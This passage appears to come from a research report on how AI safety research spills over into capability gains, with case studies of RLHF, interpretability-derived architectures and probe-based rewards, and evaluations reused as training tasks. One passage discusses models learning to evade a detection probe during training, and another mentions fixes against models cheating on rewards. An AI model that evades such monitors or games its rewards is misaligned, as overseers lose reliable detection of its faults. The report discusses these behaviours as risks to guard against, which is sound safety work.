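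The two assumptions give fairly similar results for moderate floors but completely different results for severe ones. The result for the AI Futures shares, where a spillover doubles effective capability compute, is therefore the least certain of the three. With only 5% of compute left for capability research, the company would struggle to test and use what its safety teams discovered. But it would also have a strong incentive to run those tests as safety research, and if it succeeded, the two kinds of compute would become better substitutes.

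The square root may also be wrong for large cuts. Tadepalli's equation counts AI systems as research labour, and those systems run on chips, so a company that loses research compute loses researchers as well as experiments. In one simulation with another model of AI progress, a tenfold cut in research compute slowed progress about sixfold, with a range of 3.5 to 8, compared with 3.2 under Gan's formula. If the relationship in that simulation also holds for smaller cuts, a spillover that turned a tenfold cut into a fivefold one would reduce the slowdown from about 6 times to about 3.5. When progress depends more strongly on compute, a severe floor is more effective, but each unit of spillover also saves more time.

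### When one idea outweighs its compute

A fixed coefficient also implies that spillovers grow smoothly with safety compute, but discoveries are rare and vary greatly in value. Suppose capability research loses 20 points of compute and, on the first day, a safety project finds a method that makes capability research 10% faster and that nobody else would have found. The relative pace rises from 0.775 to 0.852, as the formula would predict for a χ of about 0.3 across all safety research. If that project used a thousandth of the company's compute, its own coefficient would be around 60, and every other project's could be zero.

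The average spillover from such projects does little to predict the next one. A regulator might see no spillover for a year and then a large one in a month. But a single idea would have to be very important to cancel a floor's slowdown completely. It would have to make capability research 29% faster from the start, or more than three times as fast under the AI Futures shares.

Such ideas matter more if better methods, rather than more chips, drive AI progress. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same compute, has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company trained most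 of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish also expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not become much larger.

This evidence weakens the assumption that a spillover is proportional to the compute used for the safety research. A small safety team with access to a company's best methods could produce a larger spillover than a large team running routine tests. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better algorithms takes many experiments. The capability share in Gan's formula covers those experiments as well as the final training runs, so a company that trains fairly small models can still slow down when it loses chips.

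Some ideas also become more valuable with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example about mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each input. The design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but make a run with 100,000 times the compute four times as efficient. A small safety experiment could therefore turn up an idea that helps the next frontier model far more than the experiment's results suggest. But the researchers could just as easily overlook the idea, because the gain looks trivial at their scale. Finding out whether the gain grows takes a larger test, and a company with little compute left for capability research can run fewer of those.

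## RLHF as the disputed case

Researchers who worried about the risks of advanced AI adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. RLHF has become the best-known example of a possible capability spillover, but people who followed the work closely disagree about how large the spillover was. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research, guesses that his part in it brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT would bring powerful AI forward by two to four months, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

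### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. This teaches it to continue text but not necessarily to be helpful, so it may follow a user's question with more questions. RLHF uses people's judgements to correct this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the direct predecessors of ChatGPT.

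The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, to produce similar ones. Supervised fine-tuning prepares a model for RLHF, but it is also the main alternative to RLHF, because a developer can stop there.

RLHF starts with a model writing four to nine answers to the same prompt, which a contractor ranks from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

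The researchers then use these pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the score, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. The formula gives a small value when the reward model assigned a high probability to the contractor's choice.

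Finally, the researchers optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a lot of training. The full reward is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

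where π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model would have given it. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, and β sets its strength. The reward model has learned only from fairly ordinary answers. Without the penalty, the language model could drift toward strange text that scores well but that no person would like. Researchers can also collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

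### From Atari games to ChatGPT

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), in which researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to reward with a hand-written formula. The researchers linked the work to concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

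Learning from human judgement predates the work of Christiano and colleagues, who cite a long line of earlier research by other groups and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. They describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error.

OpenAI researchers extended the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change the style of text from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Summarization was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, possibly because raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

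The next project checked its raters' work more closely and got better summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries the posters had written. People preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters.

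InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask for. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data.

### The InstructGPT comparison

The most famous evidence for RLHF's commercial value is a comparison in which an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who wrote examples and rated outputs. The comparison used prompts from OpenAI customers who had contributed none to the training data. The researchers scored each model by how often contractors preferred its outputs to those of a common baseline, a supervised model with 175 billion parameters.

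The gap was wider between models of equal size. When contractors compared the two 175-billion-parameter models, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples of the task. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and InstructGPT also did well on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The result is therefore fairly solid for OpenAI's customers in 2022, who mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

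However, the contractors judged how well an output served the user, not how hard a problem the model could solve. On several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, the first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-word training into the reinforcement learning. RLHF made the model far more useful while slightly lowering some measures of raw ability. It also made existing abilities easier to use. GPT-3 could answer questions about computer code, but it needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT.

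The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. Any company that believed this had a commercial reason to use RLHF, regardless of its views on safety.

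### Christiano's defence

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. In early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, he answered critics who thought the research had done more harm than good by hastening dangerous AI. His defence has four main premises.

He argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and developers had cruder ways to fix a model's most obvious faults. He expected RLHF to become more important later, but thought commercial developers would have adopted it by then anyway.

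His second premise is that others would have done the same work. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to capabilities to be small too. The record partly supports him. Several groups had studied learning from human preferences before 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues mention another group that was training a summarisation system on human ratings at the same time. The idea would clearly have spread without OpenAI's safety researchers, but it is less clear how soon anyone else would have applied it to the largest language models.

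Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would only lead to faster progress afterwards. People would underestimate language models for longer, then react more abruptly when they found out what the models could do. If spending on AI grew more slowly at first, it could grow faster later, from a lower base. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones, so he preferred early, gradual progress to a late rush. A critic could accept this premise about what happens after a delay and still believe that RLHF had a large spillover at first.

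The last premise is that harder safety work needed RLHF. Several proposals for supervising very capable AI, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, involve learning from expensive human evaluations. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. A working version would let researchers study where the method failed.

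This premise is in some tension with the claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because safety researchers would then have got it without Christiano's help. One critic argued that his work must therefore have been neutral overall. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters in most of science, and that the downsides and benefits of getting RLHF earlier still need to be compared. He is right that the two claims are compatible, but the stronger one is, the weaker the other must be. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived only a month later, safety research gained only a month's head start.

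Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but he called them wild guesses. They cover one person's contribution, including language model work unrelated to RLHF, so they are not an estimate for RLHF as a whole.

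### Habryka's objection

Habryka objected to the premise about revenue. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, which he attributed mostly to RLHF because he thought it was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft.

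He also doubted that others would have done the work. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. When Christiano suggested that John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway, Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had warned him about its commercial effects.

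Christiano thought other changes explained more of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had made it free and easy to try, and had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users, whereas earlier models mainly served software developers. The underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and the public had not noticed. He expected that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

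The disagreement narrowed when the two discussed numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building powerful AI and that a race between large companies could have further effects.

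If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's estimate, it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. Christiano's view implies a much smaller figure, because he thought ChatGPT would have done almost as well without RLHF. He also suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward and by how long. This measure fits the definition of a spillover better than a lump sum does.

### Later evidence

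Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half in response. But both sides would expect a free and unusually good chatbot to grow rapidly, so the user numbers are weak evidence of how much of the growth came from RLHF.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable, but his argument relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had used only supervised training. Another commentator pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself far more than other supervised models did, which suggested that Microsoft had trained it badly. If so, its behaviour does not show how good a well-trained chatbot without RLHF would have been.

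InstructGPT allows a better comparison because the researchers used both methods on the same underlying model. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its supervised counterpart 73% of the time. That counts against Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well, but not decisively. A 73% preference can reflect many small improvements, and OpenAI had done only limited supervised training. It could have collected more examples or improved them over several rounds.

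Schulman considered that alternative in a 2024 interview with Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He thought an outside developer with access to GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, could have made something fairly similar without reinforcement learning. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. The developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, which would not have been easy but could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT.

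Schulman's account is probably the best available evidence on the question. It supports Christiano on whether a substitute existed, but it supports Habryka on how easy the substitute was, since editing a model's answers over several rounds is slower and more complicated than plain imitation. The account is still a judgement in hindsight by someone who had spent years working on reinforcement learning, and nobody ran an experiment to test it.

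Schulman also told Patel that the chat format improved the training. Raters had found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed text helpfully, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning. Schulman thought that adding a chat interface to it would have produced something fairly close to ChatGPT, though less accurate about facts and its own limits. The interface and training data therefore mattered as well as the algorithm, as Christiano had argued.

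The evidence makes it unlikely that ChatGPT depended entirely on RLHF or owed almost nothing to it. It does not show how much longer OpenAI would have needed to build a similar product without RLHF, which determines the spillover. A delay of a few months to ChatGPT seems plausible, but this would have delayed powerful AI by much less, because many other things also drove investment and research. Habryka's estimate of four to eight weeks is therefore probably too high for RLHF alone, but not impossible.

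### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and reinforcement learning has since produced large gains in mathematics and programming. The 2023 estimates do not account for these gains. If the new training method developed from RLHF, the spillover could be considerably larger than either Christiano or Habryka thought.

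The main difference between the two kinds of training is the source of the reward. RLHF rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. At ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI noted that this left "no source of truth" during reinforcement learning, which made it hard to stop the model from giving plausible but wrong answers. Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that such checks could be enough when its R1-Zero model learned to reason without human ratings or a learned reward model. For the finished product, R1, DeepSeek added training on human preferences to make it more helpful and less harmful.

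RLHF borrowed from earlier work on automatic rewards for text. Ziegler and colleagues cite research from 2015 onward that used reinforcement learning to improve translations and summaries, with a formula that scored each output by its overlap with human-written text. Their penalty for drifting away from the original model came from another group, which had earlier worked with rewards based on the rules of music theory. PPO is a general algorithm, suitable for games and robots as well as language, and DeepSeek used a variant of it for R1-Zero.

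RLHF did give developers practice in running reinforcement learning on large language models. Christiano recalls that the 2019 project required building a lot of software to do this. Much of that work can be reused with other sources of reward, because once the reward model exists, the rest is what Christiano and colleagues call "a traditional reinforcement learning problem". A team with a working RLHF system could replace the reward model with a program that checks answers and keep many of the other parts.

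Reasoning models would therefore probably have arrived without RLHF, but perhaps somewhat later. Even a month's head start on a method that makes research 10% faster would save about as much time as Christiano guessed all his work from 2017 to 2020 had saved. Reasoning models also improve raw ability, whereas InstructGPT mostly made existing ability more useful. This indirect effect may be the larger part of RLHF's spillover, but it is also harder to trace.

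### RLHF under a safety floor

Most uses of RLHF today should not count toward a safety floor. Companies that use it to prepare a chatbot for release are developing a product, and they would do so even without a floor. If regulators counted that compute, a company could meet part of the floor without doing any additional safety research. Ouyang and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2022, noting that companies commonly train models on human data to make them work well for a specific use rather than to advance alignment.

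New research on RLHF is harder to classify. Christiano himself doesn't think progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and thinks each project should address an important failure. One of his examples is training models to give correct answers when human overseers cannot easily judge them. This is a serious safety problem, but a solution would also be valuable to any company that sells AI for expert work. Safety researchers have also disagreed about trying to reduce the number of human judgements RLHF needs. One liked the idea because experts could then spend longer on each judgement. Another did not normally recommend work on improving RLHF, and thought it better done in private, because it probably helps alignment but may also boost capabilities. The AI Futures Project's floor would normally require companies to publish such work.

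In 2017, a regulator would have had little reason to exclude RLHF. The researchers gave a safety motive, the experiments involved games and simulated robots, and the language models that later made the method profitable did not yet exist. Even Dean and Larsen's strict rule against mixed research would have excluded it only if someone had foreseen the commercial use. The work also needed little compute, so a company could have produced the same spillover under a 1% floor as under a 25% floor.

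RLHF is a poor guide to the average safety project because it is famous for having succeeded. Christiano's group also worked on methods for breaking difficult questions into easier ones and for having models debate. He expected these methods to show interesting results with fairly small language models, but later judged that they needed models about 100 times as large. The same researchers, with the same motives, produced one method that helped build a hugely popular product and others that had little visible effect on capabilities.

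Leaving RLHF out of the average would also be a mistake. Suppose that one safety project in 50, such as RLHF, brings powerful AI forward by eight weeks and the other 49 have no effect. The average is then about one day per project. The estimate would be 50 times the true average if RLHF were treated as typical, and zero if it were excluded as an exception.

Companies also have much stronger reasons to look for such methods now than in 2017. Few people outside safety research then thought that training on expensive human judgements was practical, so safety researchers could get well ahead of everyone else. Today a capability team would probably find an equally profitable idea sooner. Safety research would therefore provide a shorter head start, although each month of it could matter more because companies can now turn a new method into a product quickly.

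## Interpretability research as a source of capability gains

Interpretability research studies how AI models work internally. Few capability gains clearly trace back to it, and the best-documented case is indirect. In 2022, researchers designing a faster kind of language model borrowed tests from Anthropic's work on how models copy patterns in text. Leading open models now use later relatives of that design, which would probably have been developed anyway. A 2026 method that trains a model on its own internal signals may prove to be a more direct route from interpretability to capability gains.

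### Methods and possible uses

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns them into long lists of numbers called activations. These pass through many layers of calculation before the model picks the next token. Developers specify how a model learns, but they don't choose what each part computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those parts compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods.

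Interpretability researchers look for features (patterns of activations that stand for a concept) and circuits (connected parts that together carry out a computation). One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. For example, researchers can record the activations on many true and false statements and train a probe to tell the two apart. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits activations into a large set of features without labelled examples. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's output changes.

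Capability researchers could use such knowledge to improve a model's architecture (the layout of its layers). If they know which mechanism gives a model some ability, they can look for a more efficient layout that has the same mechanism. They can also look for faults. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention sinks (tokens that draw a lot of a model's attention regardless of their meaning) and of unusually large activations with "numerous fundamental improvements". Much of that study was informal, so it counts as interpretability research only if the term is defined broadly.

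Interpretability could also help developers choose training data. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) connects changes inside a network with trends in how well it learns overall, which could help a developer notice harmful repetition in the training data. Another possible use is steering, which means changing a finished model's behaviour by adjusting its features. *Control Reinforcement Learning* trains a separate policy to choose which features to amplify at each token. The method is mainly used to find out which features affect the output, but a developer could try it to get better answers.

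### H3 and Hyena

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) investigated why and introduced a new layer called H3.

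Fu and colleagues took their approach from interpretability research. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Harry Potter" once, an induction head can help the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". The Anthropic researchers argued that this mechanism explains most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its input. Fu and colleagues turned a simple version of it into a test, in which a model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker. In a second test, associative recall, the model had to remember several pairs of tokens.

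A small model with attention scored 100% on both tests. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the first, where guessing would give 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were poor at recalling what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens across a text. They built the H3 layer to do both. One part keeps a short record of recent tokens, another can retain a token for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs with the current input lets the layer compare tokens. H3 scored 100% on the first test and 99.8% on the second.

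The improvement carried over to ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained several models with about 125 million parameters on the same amount of web text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A Transformer scored 20.6. The other results compare H3 with Gated State Spaces, one of the older layers:

| Layer | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
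| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed almost 90% of the gap between the older layer and the Transformer. But the best models were hybrids that kept two attention layers. The hybrid with the older layer beat the Transformer by 0.8 points, and using H3 instead added only 0.2 points. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the Transformer therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer, which did not require knowing about induction heads.

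Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) removed attention altogether in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They described their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder by using longer texts and larger vocabularies. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, their Hyena model scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. At 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted ordinary text about as well as a Transformer with roughly 18% less training computation, but a smaller version saved almost no computation.

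Poli and colleagues also found that their tests ranked designs in the same order as performance on ordinary text did. This may be the most useful thing capability researchers took from interpretability, because a test that takes little compute can help them decide which designs justify an expensive training run. But Fu and colleagues could have found the same weakness without the work on induction heads, since associative recall dates from 2016 research on memory in neural networks. The induction heads work added a strong reason to think the weakness mattered for language.

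### From H3 to Kimi K3

H3 influenced designs that became standard layers in leading models, although H3 and Hyena themselves did not. Gu and Dao (2023) based *Mamba* partly on H3's layout and used the induction-heads task to explain what earlier state space models lacked. Those models applied the same fixed rule to every token, whereas what Mamba retains depends on the content. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size.

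*KVBuffer* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models use Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, and that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses a layer called Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet's inventors presented it as an improvement on Mamba-2. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet by letting a model forget different parts of its memory at different rates. *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the Chinese company Moonshot AI built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model on Kimi Delta Attention. At its release in July 2026, the model scored just below GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

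These layers mainly make models cheaper to run, and Raschka sees the same trend in other recent models in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers are of the new kind, so its memory of earlier tokens takes about a quarter of the usual space. Moonshot tested an earlier, smaller hybrid model and found that it performed better than a version with full attention and wrote up to six times as fast on million-token inputs. Savings like these let a company run more AI agents and experiments on the same chips.

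Research on induction heads deserves little of the credit for the designs of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5. Several inventions came between that research and Kimi K3, and some of them have independent roots. Gated DeltaNet, for example, takes its name from the decades-old delta rule. Three teams independently arrived at Qwen3.5's ratio of three new layers to one attention layer, and experiments with other ratios supported the choice. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) credits the H3 hybrid with showing that a little attention makes up for the weakness of state space models, but the older hybrid had nearly the same results. The work on induction heads may have brought these designs forward by some weeks or months, but there is no sign that they depended on it.

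### The debate over publication

Concern about H3 helped prompt a debate among safety researchers in 2023. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) collected the arguments in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Publishing a result lets more people build on it, gives researchers feedback and draws academics into the field. However, the result might also contain an idea for a better model, inspire someone else to find one, or help capability teams see sooner why an experiment failed.

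Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capability papers that induction heads had inspired. They thought work on interpreting particular networks had otherwise caused very few capability gains, since most progress had come from broad insights and trial and error. But they suspected that interpretability was too far behind to be useful for anything yet, and that better tools would help both safety and capabilities. They recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Foundational insights seemed riskiest to them, while methods that only detect something, such as probes, seemed safer.

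Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, mostly wanted to go "full steam ahead" because he valued a large, open field more than he feared indirect effects on capabilities. But he did not want the field to reward people for making models better. If Nate Soares could have coordinated everyone, he would have created a large community that shared research only among its members and promised not to use it for capabilities. Another contributor thought alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand. He expected this understanding to bring massive capability gains, because people had found current architectures largely by guesswork.

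Supporters of publication also argued that a useful result would speed up interpretability by a larger percentage than capability research, because interpretability had far fewer researchers. Opponents argued that, for the same reason, a published result would reach more people who wanted to build stronger models than people who wanted to make them safe. Both sides overlook that capability researchers, being more numerous, would also have found the idea sooner on their own.

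The argument about percentages also supports publishing better than it shows that spillovers are small. If a paper speeds up safety research by 10% and capabilities by 0.1%, most safety researchers would probably want it published, but powerful AI still arrives slightly sooner. One participant approvingly quoted the view that getting capabilities six months earlier would be worth it if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. The publication rule in the AI Futures Project's floor would leave less room for such choices.

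### Internal signals as training rewards

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, explains in *Intentional design* that it aims to use them to guide what models learn. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Features as Rewards*, where they sought to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. Their dataset contained about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

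Probes first find the factual claims in an answer and estimate which are false. The model can then keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. These probes do much the same job as the reward model in RLHF, but they take a model's activations as input. Prasad and colleagues trained them to imitate the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more powerful model.

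The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false statements on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which led it to make fewer false statements in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without reinforcement learning, Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31%, roughly half the full system's reduction.

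The trained model was more useful for factual writing, but its raw ability, as measured by standard tests, hardly changed. For instance, it scored 0.7 points higher on school mathematics and 2 points lower on a broad test of knowledge.

The method's low cost may matter more for capabilities. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, because Gemini with search is an expensive alternative and the $3,818 excludes the cost of the Gemini labels used to train them. Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with a cheap judge, Gemma itself. When each picked the best of 256 attempts to fix a false claim, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. All the attempts came from the untrained model, so the result does not show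 how well Gemma would have learned from its own grades.

If a model's activations contain a reliable signal of quality, a probe that reads this signal could provide rewards using little compute. That could help capability researchers extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check, such as judging whether a research idea is promising. One result on hallucinations in a fairly small model is weak evidence for this, and a probe can only reward what some model already represents internally. But the result weakens Hobbhahn and Chan's view that probes are relatively safe to publish, since a probe built for detection can also be used as a reward.

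This use also carries a safety risk, because a model might learn to evade the probe. To make that harder, Goodfire ran its detection probe on a frozen copy of the model during training, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes still worked about equally well on the trained model, but stronger models may be better at evading such probes.

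### Simpler methods and the spillover coefficient

Interpretability has often done no better than simpler methods. In 2025, the AxBench comparison found that plain prompting steered models better than any of the internal methods it tested. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the most serious safety failures.

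Most of this evidence concerns safety, but it applies to capabilities too. A capability team has little use for a complicated way of steering a model if a well-written prompt works better. However, the success of simple probes, which Goodfire's results depend on, suggests that some interpretability tools can help capability work. Interpretability's spillover is therefore likely to come from a few simple tools and ideas, while most attempts to map a model's circuits in detail contribute almost nothing to capabilities for now.

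Gan's formula shows how large the spillover coefficient, χ, might be. Suppose a floor leaves capability research with 30% of compute and puts 5% into additional interpretability research. If that research makes capabilities advance 1% faster, its χ is about 0.12, and if it makes them advance 8% faster, its χ is 1. Neither H3 nor Goodfire's results suggest a steady gain of even 1%, so a reasonable guess is that χ for typical interpretability work today is between 0 and 0.1. This is below the 0.2 that Gan assumes for safety research as a whole, though one idea as influential as induction heads could raise it for a time.

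If interpretability succeeds, χ could rise well above that. Tools that reliably showed why a training run was failing, or which data a model needed, would be valuable in nearly every capability project. If they made capabilities advance 10% faster in the same example, χ would be about 1.3. But companies would then want to pay for this research themselves, so a mandate would add less of it.

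## Evaluations, reliability and oversight work

Much safety work produces things that developers also need for training. Tests of dangerous abilities can become practice tasks, fixes that stop models from cheating make rewards more accurate, and better oversight provides feedback on work that no program can grade. So far, the documented spillovers are small compared with what developers make for themselves. The largest spillovers may come from AI systems built to automate safety research, because capability researchers can use most of the same tools.

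### Evaluations as training material

An evaluation of a dangerous ability consists of tasks and a way to grade the results, and reinforcement learning needs the same two things. A company can train a model on the tasks and reward it for good grades. Even without such training, researchers can compare methods by their scores and choose the ones that score higher.

The clearest documented case of reuse began at OpenAI. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) collected 75 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, to measure how well AI agents can build and train models. The best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. They suggested using the test in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which track whether AI could do AI research by itself. OpenAI published the code.

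A year later, three Stanford researchers, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), used 12 of the tasks for training in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on each task separately for one to three days, using the task's own grade as the main reward. It then outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had only been prompted, by 22% on average.

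This shows that a safety test can work as a training environment, but it is weak evidence of a gain in general ability. The researchers scored the model on the same tasks it had practised, and they used the best of 128 attempts. They had also chosen tasks for which the untrained model could already produce a valid solution. Other researchers have since built environments meant for training from the start. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) criticises existing platforms for lacking realistic training scenarios and offers an environment where agents can practise machine learning engineering.

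Developers would have had plenty of similar material without OpenAI's test, because the Kaggle competitions were already public. Chan and colleagues' contribution was to screen 586 of them by hand and package the best. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents do most of this work. The agents turn past competitions into tasks with hidden test data, run each task and fix its faults before people make a final check.

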